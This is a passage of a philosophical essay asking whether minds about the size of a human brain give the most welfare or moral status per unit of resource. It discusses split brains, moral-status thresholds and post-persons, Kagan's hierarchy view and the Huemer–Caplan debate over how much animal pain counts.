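A commenter on Trammell's post, who used to work at Rethink Priorities, doubts that unpleasantness spreads over an experience the way colours spread over the visual field. Pain has a sensory part, which has a location, and an affective part, which is how bad it feels. Some of the same brain structures are active in physical pain, in distress at someone else's pain and in the pain of rejection, which has no location in the body. The brain already records where an injury is, so recording it again in the system that makes the injury feel bad would be wasteful. If unpleasantness is a single overall quantity, larger experiences need not contain more of it.

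Trammell replied that people plainly feel pain in one hand and not in the other. He thinks this is useful because pain in a burning hand guides action better than a general sense that things have got worse. The commenter answered that attention drawn to the hand could guide action just as well, without any separate field of unpleasantness, but added that the question isn't settled as far as he knows. The example of the aching arms doesn't settle it either. Two aches might be worse than one because the unpleasantness covers more of the experience, or because they combine into one stronger unpleasant feeling, and we probably can't tell which by introspection.

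Someone could also reject the premise, shared by Trammell and Fischer, that split-brain patients house two subjects. The philosopher Elizabeth Schechter has defended it on the grounds that each hemisphere can support experience and that a person can't combine what the two hemispheres know when speaking or reasoning. Gottlieb, who reviewed the question for Rethink Priorities, objects that experiences might still be felt together even if the person can't report or use them together. He gives at most a 10 per cent chance that these patients contain more than one subject. Even at 10 per cent, a person who otherwise agreed with Fischer would expect the ice bath to be only about 1.1 times as bad after the operation.

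Tomasik describes a case in which it is easier to believe in two subjects. A scientist moves half of someone's brain into an empty human body and helps both halves adapt, so that two people then live separate lives. The law would presumably give them two votes, and Tomasik suspects that most of us would feel more concern for the pair than for the original person. This supports Fischer's side, but each half has also rewired itself to run a whole body and would now feel cold all over, so Trammell could also say that the experiences have grown.

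### Does the growth rate change at human size?

Each argument depends on an assumption about what produces welfare, and each assumption implies a way in which welfare grows.

| Assumption | Growth with brain size | Most efficient size |
|---|---|---|
| Only the strength of a feeling relative to the rest of the mind matters | None | The smallest mind with any welfare |
| Larger brains use more neurons for each thing that matters | Power law, exponent below 1 | Small |
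| Every part contributes the same amount | Proportional | All sizes tie |
| Parts contribute through their interactions | Power law, exponent above 1 | As large as possible |
| Every overlapping subsystem counts fully | Exponential | As large as possible |

None of the assumptions depends on a particular brain size, so none is a reason to expect growth to speed up or slow down near our own. Some do imply a change in the growth rate when combined with facts about brains, but not near human brain size. For example, if welfare depended on the number of connections, it could grow as the square of the number of neurons as long as every neuron could connect with every other. Human neurons have about 7,000 connections each on average. If that were the limit, welfare would grow only in proportion to the number of neurons once a brain had more than about 7,000 of them, and many insects have more than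 that.

Capacity for welfare might also plateau as brains get larger. Tomasik quotes someone whose best guess is that the capacity for suffering rises ever more slowly with the number of neural connections, and who wouldn't be surprised if it mostly levelled off before brains reached the size of a fish's or even an insect's. Pain might be a simple enough function for this to be true. But then the many extra neurons in a human brain would add very little capacity for welfare.

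Scoring minds by their traits could make capacity for welfare appear to plateau exactly at human brain size, because the traits are chosen from those humans have. As Trammell describes it, Rethink Priorities began with ways in which humans can feel good or bad and checked how many of them each animal shares. A far larger mind might have all of these and many kinds of feeling that we lack, but the additional ones would not raise its score. It could score higher than us only through something like faster experience.

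Human-sized brains are the most efficient only if one has more capacity for welfare than two half-sized brains, and two have more than one double-sized brain. Trammell's view of the split brain narrowly supports the first condition, but his reasoning implies that joining two human brains would lose nothing. Fischer's view would support the second, because if cutting a brain in two nearly doubles its capacity for welfare, joining two people's brains should nearly halve their combined capacity. But his reasoning also implies that cutting one human brain in half increases its capacity. Efficiency would peak at human size only if Trammell were right about dividing a human brain and Fischer were right about joining two, and one would then have to explain why the rule changes between the two operations.

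## Does moral status stop rising once a being is a person?

Moral status could level off near the human level even if capacity for welfare does not. Many philosophers hold that ordinary adult humans have *full moral status*, and that nothing could have more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes full status as involving a very strong presumption against killing a being, experimenting on it or making it suffer. Some philosophers add a strong reason to help it. Philosophers often call a being with this status a person, whether or not it is human. An intelligent alien could be a person, and many philosophers deny that a human embryo is one.

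Human-sized minds could have the most moral status per unit of resources if status stops rising once a being is a person, and if a person needs a brain about as large as ours. The first condition is an ethical question, and the second is a factual one.

### Accountability for reasons

The philosopher Allen Buchanan gave the best-known defence of a plateau in 2009, when he asked whether enhancing people's minds could also raise their moral status. Nicholas Agar, in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, quotes Buchanan's main claims before disputing them. They fit together as follows:

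1. A person's status rests on the capacity to be accountable for reasons, which means being able to give reasons for one's actions, understand other people's reasons and act on them.
2. This capacity works as a threshold. Once a being has enough of it to hold others to account and to answer for itself, reasoning better doesn't raise its status.
3. All beings who pass the threshold have equal status. Buchanan calls this the moral equality assumption.
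4. Nobody has described a higher threshold that would bring a higher status.

He concludes that improving a human's reasoning would presumably produce "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being".

The argument is persuasive because so much changes when a being can respond to reasons. A parent may pick up a toddler who is running towards a road, but has to talk an adult out of a dangerous plan. We can also blame adults, make agreements with them and ask for their consent. Buchanan doesn't see how more of the same capacity could change so much again. If one neighbour reasons ten times better than another, we still owe both an explanation when we block their drive, and both still owe us one when they block ours.

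Buchanan doesn't claim to have proved that a higher status is impossible. He warns that being unable to imagine one doesn't make the idea contradictory, but thinks that anyone who believes in a higher threshold should say what it would be like.

### Beings far superior to us

Beings with a higher moral status than persons are called *post-persons* in this debate. David DeGrazia tried to describe such beings by imagining a population of genetically enhanced humans in the year 2145. They typically learn ten to twelve languages, and they can easily tell how their genes and upbringing influence their choices. They are impartial whenever morality requires it, and their judgment is as good under stress as at leisure. They give in to temptation so rarely that they regard anyone who does as having a psychological disorder. DeGrazia thinks these enhanced humans would be good candidates for post-persons.

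DeGrazia argues that post-persons would have about as much justification for ranking themselves above us as we have for ranking ourselves above animals. Someone might object that humans are accountable and dogs aren't, whereas post-persons would only be more accountable than we are. He replies that accountability comes in degrees, even among dogs and children. We expect a well-trained dog not to bite family friends, and a small child not to hit other children, though we hold neither fully responsible. If dogs have a lower status than humans because they are so much less accountable, humans should have a lower status than post-persons for the same reason.

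DeGrazia is inclined to give up levels of moral status altogether, and he doesn't conclude that post-persons would outrank us. He would instead explain differences in treatment by differences in what is at stake. If four people and a dog are in a lifeboat that can hold only four of them, the dog has the least to lose by dying. On this view too, post-persons would have the same status as humans, but so would every being that can feel, down to the simplest. Status would stop rising at whatever brain size feeling requires, which is probably far smaller than ours.

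Buchanan answered that DeGrazia's post-persons would be more admirable than us but not higher in status. We already make this distinction among humans, since a saint deserves more admiration than an ordinary person but has no stronger right to life. Buchanan also denied that dogs are even slightly accountable for reasons. An owner can train a dog to stay off the sofa, but can't ask it to justify having been there. In his reply to critics, *Genetic Enhancement, Post-persons, and Moral Status* (2012), DeGrazia admitted that Buchanan made a decent case about dogs. Children are a harder case for Buchanan, because they gradually learn to answer for their actions over several years.

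Buchanan also posed a dilemma for DeGrazia. If status simply rises with accountability, there are indefinitely many statuses, and ordinary adults differ in status too. If there is a second threshold instead, DeGrazia has to say where it is. Buchanan can't locate his own threshold exactly either, but he can say that a being who passes it gains a place in the practice of giving and asking for reasons. Nothing on DeGrazia's list of talents opens a comparable new practice.

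### Room for a higher threshold

Thomas Douglas thinks beings with a higher moral status than persons may be possible, and he distinguishes two kinds of threshold. Beyond a *strong* threshold, no improvement in ability affects status. Beyond a *weak* threshold, moderate improvements don't affect status, but very large ones might.

Agar illustrates weak thresholds with a language school that places students in introductory, intermediate or advanced Spanish. Small differences in knowledge between intermediate students don't affect their placement, but someone who knows far more belongs in the advanced class. Similarly, if a single weak threshold of personhood covers all accountable humans, from the least to the most capable, they are all equal, but a much more capable being could still have a higher status. Equality among humans therefore doesn't favor a strong threshold over a weak one. To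 decide between them, we would need to know what moral status beings well outside the human range would have.

Jeff McMahan argues that inviolability comes in degrees, so the fact that persons are already inviolable does not rule out a higher status. Agar, for example, thinks it would be acceptable to sacrifice a few power plant workers if a reactor would otherwise destroy a town. Even if it is right to sacrifice one innocent person when that is the only way to save a million others, a being might have such a high status that sacrificing it to save a million humans would be wrong. This explains what a higher status would mean, but not what a being would have to be like to deserve it.

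### Statuses we could not describe

Agar thinks the most serious obstacle to his view is that no one has described a higher threshold, and he thinks he can explain why. He assumes that a being's status depends on how it can think. Anyone who properly understands a way of thinking can do it, at least badly and slowly. For example, someone who understands Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete can reproduce its main steps with pencil and paper. So if we properly understood the reasoning that makes a being a post-person, we could do it ourselves and would already be post-persons. A being just below a threshold might notice that beings above the threshold treat it worse than they treat each other, without understanding why.

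A sheep can't describe what makes humans persons, but it can't describe what makes sheep sentient either, so its inability doesn't seem to show a special barrier between statuses. Humans can describe many abilities they lack, such as a bat's ability to find insects by echo. Agar gives us a reason not to treat our failure to describe a higher status as strong evidence against one, but he needs a separate argument that one exists.

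His argument is inductive. There is a limit to how well anyone can know English, because a person could in principle know every word and rule its speakers know. There is no such limit in mathematics, and Agar thinks that practical reasoning, or reasoning about what to do, is similarly unlimited. In the small part of the range that we know, he counts three moral statuses:

- Rocks have a status of zero.
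- Sheep, toads and other sentient animals that are not persons matter, but less than persons do.
- Persons matter most.

He argues that it would be surprising if the unlimited range above us contained no higher moral status. He compares this argument to the search for intelligent life on other planets, but considers his stronger because it starts from three known cases rather than one.

Agar adds that we should, in principle, defer to sincere beings who reason much better than we do. Similarly, he accepts that 0.999 recurring equals 1 because better mathematicians tell him so, though it still seems absurd to him. But we don't know what these better reasoners would conclude about moral status. Even in DeGrazia's story, the post-persons disagree about whether they have higher moral status than we do.

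Someone who agrees with Singer would count only two statuses, since everything that can feel has the same one. Each step on Agar's list also brings in a new kind of ability, first feeling and then responding to reasons, so the list gives little support to the idea that more of the same ability would bring another step. Even if the earlier steps did show that there is another, they wouldn't show where it is. Someone who had seen ice melt and water boil might correctly guess that still more heat would produce something new, as it does when steam becomes plasma, but they wouldn't know at what temperature. If Agar is right that a fourth status exists, it could begin at minds twice as capable as ours or a million times as capable.

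### Higher status is not the same as a better world

Agar thinks that post-persons are possible but that it would be wrong to create them. Humans perform painful and lethal experiments on rhesus monkeys to find treatments for human diseases. If these experiments led to a new treatment for Parkinson's disease, we would offer it to a monkey only after every human patient had received adequate treatment. Post-persons might be justified in treating us the same way. Agar calls them "especially morally needy beings". Their needs would take precedence over ours, but those needs wouldn't exist if we didn't create post-persons.

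Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, points out that humans often mistreat monkeys, whereas Agar assumes that post-persons would never mistreat us. If morality required post-persons to compensate us generously, we might be no worse off. Their lives might also be good enough to justify the harm to us. Douglas imagines a godlike observer deciding whether to add persons to a world that contains only other animals. Adding them would make the animals worse off, but it isn't clear that it would be wrong.

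Neither of them thinks high status is valuable by itself. Douglas's case for creating post-persons depends on their having rich and fulfilling lives. If we multiply a being's welfare by its status, as in the formula from Rethink Priorities, a miserable post-person makes the world worse than an equally miserable human does. Someone looking for the best size of mind therefore needs to know how much welfare minds of each size would have, as well as how much status.

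In an emergency, we might have to act without knowing whether a higher status exists. Clarke and Savulescu (2021), in *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status*, consider a rescuer who must choose between saving a human and saving a far more intelligent "post-human", without knowing whether the post-human has a higher status or the same one. Other things being equal, saving the human might be wrong, but saving the post-human can't be. They conclude that the rescuer should save the post-human, unless it is permissible to favour one's own group. This argument applies only when the two sides are otherwise evenly matched. If the choice is between one post-human and two humans, the rescuer needs to know how likely the higher status is and how much higher it would be.

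### A status that keeps rising

Shelly Kagan argues in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics* that moral status rises with mental capacities. The features that make a being matter morally come in degrees, and he thinks we should expect a being with more of them to count for more unless something explains why not. On his view, people count for more than other animals, and some animals count for more than others. A being with abilities far beyond ours would count for more than we do, which Kagan finds humbling but acceptable. Sebo, reviewing Kagan's book *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019), reports that Kagan thinks such beings would still have strong duties to us.

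Kagan bases status partly on capacity for well-being and partly on agency, the ability to set and pursue goals. If status also multiplies the value of well-being, this capacity counts twice, because a being with more of it can have more well-being and each unit of that well-being matters more. This can change which brain size yields the most value per unit of brain. Suppose capacity for well-being grows as brain size to the power 0.6. Small brains then yield the most well-being per unit of brain. But if status is proportional to that capacity, moral value grows as brain size to the power 1.2, and giant brains yield the most value per unit.

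The evidence for Kagan's view comes largely from intuitions about particular cases. If a human and a mouse have equally painful toothaches, Kagan thinks it more important to relieve the human's. Lloyd (2021), in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*, agrees, but thinks this is because a toothache also interferes with a human's friendships, work and learning. For a fairer test, he imagines a human and a dog who each stub a toe equally painfully. The human is doing nothing in particular, and the pain passes quickly and is immediately forgotten. Lloyd feels that neither pain matters more. Kagan agreed when Lloyd first described the case to him, but later was inclined to think that the human's pain counts for more, though less firmly than in the toothache case.

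Sebo accepts much of Kagan's reasoning but distrusts our intuitions, since we are likely to underestimate animals. He thinks every being that matters morally has the same status. If he is right, status doesn't affect which size of mind is best, as long as the mind is large enough to matter at all.

### How unequal abilities could give equal status

Adult humans differ in ability, so Kagan's view seems to imply that they also differ in moral status. He calls this the problem of normal variation. He is fairly content to say that the differences between people are trivial compared with the difference between a person and a fly, so we can ignore them in practice. But he recognises that many people want genuine equality, and he considers how status could stay constant across the normal range of human ability.

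Moral status might rise through the animal kingdom, level off at normal human ability, and perhaps rise again beyond it. Kagan objects that it is hard to see "what could be so special" about the range of abilities humans happen to have. He finds it more plausible that status rises in steps throughout and is constant within each step. Persons might be on one step, near-persons on another, and highly intelligent animals that are not persons on a third. Sebo mentions five or six levels.

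Kagan bases his levels of moral status on what he calls practical realism, the idea that moral rules have to suit the limited knowledge and motivation of the people who follow them. We couldn't keep track of a separate status for every individual, so a few broad levels are better. This may be a good reason to treat all adult humans as equals, but it depends on the limits of the people applying the rules rather than on the minds being ranked. Cleverer moral agents could manage more levels, and might then divide the human level into several.

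John Rawls described another way for unequal abilities to support equal status. A *range property* is one that something has fully as long as an underlying feature falls within a certain range. For instance, all points inside a circle are equally inside it, wherever they are. Rawls thought that people are equal because they all have moral personality, the capacity for a sense of justice and for a view about what makes life good. Having a finer sense of justice than others doesn't make someone more of a moral person.

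Range properties show that equal status is consistent with unequal abilities, but they don't explain why being inside the range should matter when one's position within it doesn't. Ian Carter's explanation is that respecting people includes not grading the abilities that qualify them for respect. An employer may assess an applicant's reasoning, but a court that gave better reasoners stronger rights would insult everyone else. If Carter is right, the same respect should stop us from ranking post-persons above ourselves, so moral status would stay level however capable minds became.

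The lower edge of the range is also hard to set. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* contrasts it with the freezing point of water and the pass mark in an exam. Physics explains why water freezes at a particular temperature, and examiners can choose a pass mark, but neither nature nor convention fixes how much ability a being needs to count as a person. Counting any ability at all as enough doesn't help much. The philosopher Richard Arneson imagines a being that sets itself a goal only three times in its life, once per decade, and each time the goal is to have lunch now. Few people would regard it as their moral equal.

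The paper concludes that a being just above the threshold of personhood can't matter very much more than one just below it, because nothing justifies putting the threshold exactly there. Suppose a dolphin is slightly below the threshold, a three-year-old child is slightly above it, and an adult is far above it. If the child and the adult are equals, and the child's interests count only a little more than the dolphin's, then the adult's interests also count only a little more than the dolphin's. If this argument is right, persons can't all have equal moral status and also matter far more than the most capable animals.

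### Three routes to superhuman standing

Eric Schwitzgebel's *Superhuman Moral Standing* describes three ways a being might matter more than a human. The simplest is to have much more of something that already counts, such as pleasure, rationality or the ability to flourish in friendship and creative work. He notes that egalitarians can reply that we don't think moody people, who feel more joy and more misery, deserve more consideration than placid ones, or that more rational people deserve more than less rational ones. There may be a level that is enough for full status, in which case superhumans would be our equals however far they exceeded it.

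Schwitzgebel thinks superhumans might still have priority over us in two ways. They might have so much more of the relevant ability that they differ from us in kind, as with a weak threshold. Or they might have so much more at stake that we should usually help them first, just as a utilitarian who regards humans and mice as equals will usually help the human. In the second case, moral weight keeps rising after moral status levels off, so equal status doesn't protect human-sized minds when their interests compete with those of larger ones.

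A being could also have a new kind of capacity. Sea turtles can presumably feel pleasure and pain but can't think about ethical rules, while humans can do both. There might be a third morally important capacity that humans can't imagine, just as turtles can't understand cryptocurrency. Someone who thinks that only one capacity matters, such as the capacity for pleasure, can reject this possibility, but someone who thinks that several matter has no clear reason to believe that humans have all of them. Buchanan's challenge to describe the higher threshold applies fully here, and Schwitzgebel admits that he can present the idea only abstractly.

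The remaining route starts from the difficulty of counting minds. Schwitzgebel finds it attractive to give each person equal weight, but some future artificial minds might split, merge and overlap. He imagines a "fission-fusion monster" that can divide into a hundred copies and later merge again, and asks whether it should count as one person, a hundred, or something in between. He also imagines a huge entity that has about as much mental activity as several humans but is neither fully unified nor clearly divisible into separate people. We might give it the weight of several people without thinking that any one person can have a higher status than another.

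The claim that giant minds waste resources is harder to defend when it is unclear how many people a mind counts as. Suppose ten people join their brains into one large mind, with nothing lost. If each person counts equally and the large mind is one person, nine-tenths of their combined status disappears, and ten separate humans are a far better use of the same resources. If the large mind counts as roughly ten people, their combined status stays about the same. So if status stops rising at personhood, human-sized minds are a better use of resources than giant ones only if we count a giant mind as one person, however much is going on inside it.

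### Humans with severe cognitive disabilities

Some people have such severe cognitive disabilities that they will never be able to discuss reasons with anyone. Most of us think it would be just as wrong to kill one of them for her organs as to kill anyone else. If full moral status depends on being accountable for reasons, these people don't have it, and their status may be closer to that of an animal with similar abilities. McMahan is willing to give up the common intuition about such cases. Lloyd thinks the great majority of people would find this implication unacceptable.

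Lowering the threshold would avoid this problem. Full status might require only the ability to feel, or to want something and act on it. Almost all humans would meet that standard, though not infants born without a cerebrum, the part of the brain that includes the cortex. Many animals would meet it too. The plateau would then start far below the human level, possibly with insects, and would include beings whose brains are tiny compared with ours.

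An individual's status might instead depend on what is normal for its species. Clarke and Savulescu discuss McMahan's example of a "superchimp", a chimpanzee that acquires the mental abilities of a ten-year-old child. It would surely deserve to be treated like a ten-year-old, even though chimpanzees normally have much less ability. Lloyd adds a case in which gene editing splits humanity into two species that can't interbreed. By coincidence, every child in one species' next generation is born with a severe cognitive disability, while only a few in the other are. It would be absurd to give the disabled children in the first species lower status than those in the second when their abilities are the same.

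Kagan proposes that status depends partly on what an individual could have been. A woman who suffered brain damage before birth could easily have grown up to reason like other adults, so on his view her status is higher than that of a dog with similar abilities. A dog could have been a person only in a world very different from ours. Kagan also counts what an individual will probably become, which raises the status of newborn babies.

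Lloyd objects that it isn't clear why a narrowly missed possibility should matter so much. He compares two poor children, one whose parents lost a fortune on the stock market just before the birth and one whose family has been poor for generations. The first child came much closer to being rich but doesn't have a stronger claim to help. Lloyd also points out that Kagan's proposal raises a human's status for abilities she narrowly missed, but would not lower the status of a dog born with human abilities by a genetic fluke, even though it could easily have been an ordinary dog.

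Kagan is unsure what status people with severe disabilities should have. *How to Count Animals, More or Less*, Metapsychology's review of his book, also notes that practical realism might support giving them a higher status than animals with similar abilities. If people were unwilling to follow a rule that treated disabled humans no better than those animals, that could justify a different rule.

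None of these responses ties full moral status to a brain of about human size. If full status requires accountability, some people with normal-sized brains don't meet the requirement. For example, fragile X syndrome is an inherited condition that often causes intellectual disability, yet people who have it typically have brains of ordinary size or slightly larger. If feeling is enough, beings with much smaller brains qualify. If status depends on one's species or on what one could have been, two individuals with exactly the same brain could differ in status.

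### From ability to brain size

Even if accountability were the right threshold, a being could meet it with a smaller brain than an ordinary human's. People born without a cerebellum have only about a fifth of the usual number of neurons, yet many can explain and justify what they do, as can many people with only one cerebral hemisphere. If all persons have equal status, a person without a cerebellum has about five times as much status per neuron as someone with an ordinary brain.

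Comparing humans with chimpanzees makes a threshold near the human level more plausible, at least for brains built like ours. The lowest cortical neuron count for a human adult is barely higher than a chimpanzee's. Chimpanzees don't seem to discuss reasons, so perhaps a primate needs at least seven billion cortical neurons, a little under half the usual human number, to be a person. But such a small difference in neurons seems unlikely to explain such a large difference in ability, and the organisation of the cortex probably matters more. *Homo floresiensis*, an extinct human relative from Indonesia, apparently made stone tools with a brain less than a third the size of ours, though nobody knows whether its members could hold each other to account.

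The required brain size would also depend on which ability makes a being a person, and philosophers have proposed many. Clarke and Savulescu list the ability to will something, to plan for the future, to be aware of oneself, to take part in communal relationships and to care about others. Caring about others may require a much smaller brain than arguing about reasons does.

If status rises in several steps, as Kagan suggests, the smallest mind on each step is the most efficient one there, but persons may not be the best choice overall. For example, if near-persons had half the status of persons and needed a third of the resources, they would have one and a half times as much status per unit of resource as persons.

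For humans to come out ahead of tiny minds per neuron, the higher status of persons also has to outweigh any advantage tiny minds have in welfare. On the middle estimate from Rethink Priorities, bees have about 6,400 times as much capacity for welfare per neuron as humans. If a bee's status is a tenth of a person's, bees still come out about 640 times ahead. Humans come out ahead only if the same amount of welfare counts more than 6,400 times as much in a person as in a bee. If capacity for welfare is instead proportional to the number of neurons, even a slightly higher status puts humans ahead.

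Giant persons would still do better than human-sized ones if welfare grew faster with size than resource use did. The case for human-sized minds is therefore strongest if welfare grows slowly with size, persons have thousands of times the moral status of insects, and no being with a brain much smaller than ours could be a person.

Although Buchanan's own moral theory offers the best reason to expect a plateau, it doesn't give us much reason to look for the size of mind with the most status per unit of resource. He follows Immanuel Kant in thinking that persons deserve respect and that we may not sacrifice one merely to produce more good overall. Someone who refuses to kill one person to save five isn't adding up status and choosing the larger total. A duty to respect existing persons also doesn't imply a duty to create as many persons as our resources allow.

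## Would a peak near human size be a suspicious coincidence?

If minds could be almost any size, it would be a remarkable piece of luck for the best size to be the one we happen to have. Shulman and Bostrom call such a coincidence somewhat unlikely from an impartial point of view, but they give the thought only a sentence. Spelled out, the argument might run:

1. Possible minds span many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in size, and human brains occupy a small part of that range.
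2. On an impartial view, the fact that a size is ours is no reason to expect the most value per unit of resource there.
3. So a peak near our size is improbable unless some further fact explains it.
4. Nobody has found such a fact.
5. So there is probably no peak near our size.

The first three premises only establish which side has to give an explanation. The fourth depends on evidence and arguments from brain science, theories of consciousness and ethics.

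### How improbable is it?

A honeybee has about a ninety-thousandth as many neurons as a human. Shulman and Bostrom imagine minds that do more computing than all living humans together, or about eight billion times as much as one human. If we treat neurons and computation as interchangeable, the range from the honeybee to these minds covers about fifteen orders of magnitude. Suppose value per unit of resource peaks somewhere in this range, and each order of magnitude is equally likely to contain the peak. Sizes from a third of a human brain to three human brains span a ninefold range, or 0.95 orders of magnitude, so the chance that the peak falls there is 0.95/15, or about 6 per cent.

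The answer depends heavily on which minds we include. The table's figure of 100,000 neurons for a typical small insect comes from Reflective Disequilibrium (2015).

| Range of possible minds | Orders of magnitude | Chance of a peak within a factor of three of human size |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse to ten humans | 4 | 23% |
| Small insect to elephant | 6.4 | 15% |
| Honeybee to eight billion humans | 15 | 6% |
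| One neuron to eight billion humans | 21 | 5% |
| Honeybee to 10^30 humans | 35 | 3% |

None of these ranges is obviously right. Someone who is sure that insects feel nothing should leave them out, which raises the chance, and someone who expects the future to contain minds the size of planets should extend the range upwards.

The assumption of equal chances per order of magnitude matters even more. If the peak were equally likely to fall within each additional human brain's worth of size, nearly all the probability would go to gigantic minds, and the chance of a peak near us would be about one in three billion. Equal chances per order seem fairer when we don't know even roughly how large the answer is, but this is an assumption about probability and doesn't follow from moral impartiality. The calculation also assumes that there is a peak somewhere inside the range. Under a simple power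 law the best size is at one end, so someone who gives a power law a 50 per cent chance should halve the 6 per cent.

A six per cent chance isn't very small. Evidence that was fifteen times as likely if the peak were near human size as if it were elsewhere would raise that chance to about 50 per cent. A peak near the size of a cat's brain is just as improbable in advance, yet few people would call it suspicious if someone produced good evidence for it.

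A peak near human size calls for more caution than a peak elsewhere because we have a motive to favour our own size. Somebody has to win a lottery, so we don't usually check the draw when a stranger wins, but we might if the winner is the organiser's sister. Humans would probably be inclined to rank human minds first even if they weren't the best, so the fact that many people do is weak evidence that they are the best.

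### A graph with two bends

The philosopher Michael Huemer (2016) made this accusation in detail during a debate about factory farming with the economist Bryan Caplan (2016). Caplan had pointed out that even people who campaign for animals drive cars and live in houses, though driving and building kill enormous numbers of insects, and that these people make little effort to find out whether insects feel pain. He took this as a concession that it is sometimes acceptable to cause immense pain for a minor gain, and that a key reason is the low intelligence of the creatures in pain. If so, he thought, the same could be true of farm animals.

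Huemer replied that most people doubt that insects suffer as cows do, and that if insects do suffer, it isn't obvious that we may kill them indiscriminately. He added that the main complaint about factory farms is how the animals live, not that they are killed. He suggested setting insects aside and examining Caplan's theory of when pain matters, which he drew as a graph.

The horizontal axis of the graph is intelligence, and the vertical axis is how bad a given pain is. The line is almost flat from the least intelligent creatures up to cows. Somewhere between a typical cow and a typical human, it rises to about a million times its earlier height, then quickly becomes almost flat again. Caplan needs the steep rise to maintain that the pain of billions of farm animals is unimportant while similar pain in far fewer humans is very important. He needs the flattening to avoid implying that Einstein's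 interests matter vastly more than anyone else's, or that much smarter aliens would be allowed to torture us for minor amusement.

This is very nearly the shape that would make human-sized minds the best use of resources. Slate Star Codex's 2019 blog post *Cortical Neuron Number Matches Intuitive Perceptions Of Moral Value Across Animals* gives a rough estimate of 300 million cortical neurons for a cow, about 1/53 of the human number. If a human's pain counts a million times as much as a cow's, it counts about 19,000 times as much per cortical neuron. Beyond the second bend, extra neurons add almost nothing, so the extra neurons in a giant mind are wasted.

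Huemer accepts that the theory is consistent, but he can't think of any explanation for either bend in the curve. He also doubts that anyone would find the curve obvious if they ignored what it implied for their own life. He can easily explain why people would want to believe it. The steep rise comes after all the animals we like to eat and before any of us. If the rise were only a hundredfold or a thousandfold, we would still have to change how we live, because there are so many farm animals. And if the curve didn't flatten again, cleverer beings could dismiss our suffering as we dismiss a cow's.

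He compares Caplan to someone in the era of slavery who claims that a person's moral importance drops sharply once their skin is slightly darker than a suntanned European's. Like Caplan's theory, this one is consistent but has an unexplained shift exactly where its supporter's interests require one.

Huemer would find a straight line or a simple curve more natural. He isn't convinced that intelligence matters at all, but he offers a theory that he thinks keeps what is plausible in Caplan's. On this theory, consciousness comes in degrees, and a pain is worse the more conscious it is, which is why distraction helps. Less intelligent creatures are generally less conscious, so their pains are less bad, but nothing in the theory makes the curve flatten at the human level. A cow's pain may well matter less than a human's, though Huemer doesn't believe it could matter a million times less. An infant's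 pain would also be less bad in itself than an adult's, although infants are easier to hurt and pain may do them lasting harm.

In *Yet Another Reply to Huemer on the Ethical Treatment of Animals*, Caplan accepts the graph as an accurate picture of his view. He holds that the well-being of creatures as intelligent as humans matters far more than that of cows or insects. This seems self-evident to him and, he thinks, to almost everyone who can understand the idea. He says he has tried to correct for bias and keeps getting the same answer. He also thinks the charge of bias proves too much, since a utilitarian could equally say that only bias prevents affluent people from seeing that they must give all their spare wealth to the global poor.

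Caplan also rejected the comparison with slavery because mental traits, unlike physical ones, seem to him relevant to moral value. In response to Huemer's alternative, he saw no reason why a cow would be less conscious of its pain than we are of ours. If anything, he suggested, a simple creature's mind might stay focused on survival while a more intelligent creature's mind wanders.

The point about mental traits is good, but it supports only the choice of intelligence for the horizontal axis. It does not explain why intelligence would matter so much more between cow and human than anywhere else. Caplan answers that this seems right to him, but Huemer's charge of bias undermines that kind of evidence.

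The flattening has remained part of Caplan's view. In Bet On It's *Knowledge, Reality, and Value Book Club Replies, Part 5*, he said he had never agreed that a sufficiently intelligent creature could torture us to avoid stubbing a toe, and cited the graph as proof. Five years after the debate, he reported on Econlib that at least two people he knew had changed their minds because of Huemer and none because of him, which made him suspect Huemer was right. Nine years after the debate, in Bet On It's *Ethics and Insecticide*, he still thought the graph summed up his position.

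### Three objections to the graph

Commenters on Huemer's post thought he had made the curve look stranger than it is. One of them, David Friedman, pointed out that intelligence has no unit that applies across species. A human is more intelligent than an ant, but it isn't clear what it would mean to be a million times more intelligent. Without a unit, the curve has no definite shape. If we stretch the part of the axis between cow and human, the sudden rise becomes a gentle slope.

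Friedman's objection works against a graph of intelligence, but it doesn't make the question about brain size meaningless, because neurons, energy and computing operations can all be counted. Stretching the axis also can't remove a true plateau, because if two minds of different intelligence matter equally, they do so on every scale. Another commenter noted that Huemer's own theory has a similar gap, since he would have to decide how conscious a cow is before he could draw his line.

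Other readers denied that the curve has to flatten for humans to come out equal. The writer Gwern observed that people can repeat about four digits backwards on average, with a standard deviation of about one, so even a genius would manage only a few more. Einstein's brain was also quite ordinary in weight. Another commenter guessed that on a graph that fits both a cow and an average human on a computer screen, the dots for Einstein and the average human would overlap. Caplan similarly suggested that the gap between cows and humans may be so enormous that even a straight line would give roughly his results.

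A straight line would keep humans roughly equal, but it would continue to rise past the human level. An alien a thousand times as intelligent as a human would then matter about a thousand times as much, and human-sized minds would have no advantage over larger ones. So Caplan doesn't need the second bend to make humans nearly equal, but he does need it if he also wants nothing to rank far above us.

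The reply is also weaker if we measure neurons instead of intelligence. A cow has 300 million cortical neurons and a human has 16 billion. If moral weight followed a power law and rose a millionfold between the two, the exponent would have to be about 3.5. In some studies, one adult has twice as many cortical neurons as another, and would then count about eleven times as much. The curve has to flatten somewhere within the human range to avoid this.

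A further objection is that Huemer leaves out the species between cows and humans, including monkeys, dolphins, whales and extinct relatives such as Neanderthals and *Homo habilis*. Under the same steep power law, a chimpanzee would count about a twenty-seventh as much as a human and more than 30,000 times as much as a cow. Many people would find that easier to believe than a sharp drop just below our own species. The drop may look sharp partly because the species that would have filled the gap are extinct.

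Adding species makes the rise below us less odd, but it can't help with the flattening, since we know of no species far above us. The flattening needs a separate reason, and Buchanan tries to provide one with the idea that status stops rising once a being can answer for its actions. Another commenter on Huemer's post complained that if the curve never stops rising, human authorities could have a duty to surrender all of humanity to suffer for sufficiently intelligent aliens. Most people would reject that, but being terrible for us is no evidence that a theory is false, just as being terrible for cows is no evidence against Caplan's.

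### Only some minds can ask the question

There is an innocent explanation for finding a threshold just below human brain size. Only a mind that can reflect on minds can ask which size is best. If brains in our lineage grew slowly and passed a threshold for reflection on the way, the first species to ask the question would have brains only slightly above that threshold. Similarly, when a growing child first sees over a garden wall, the top of the wall is just below the child's eyes.

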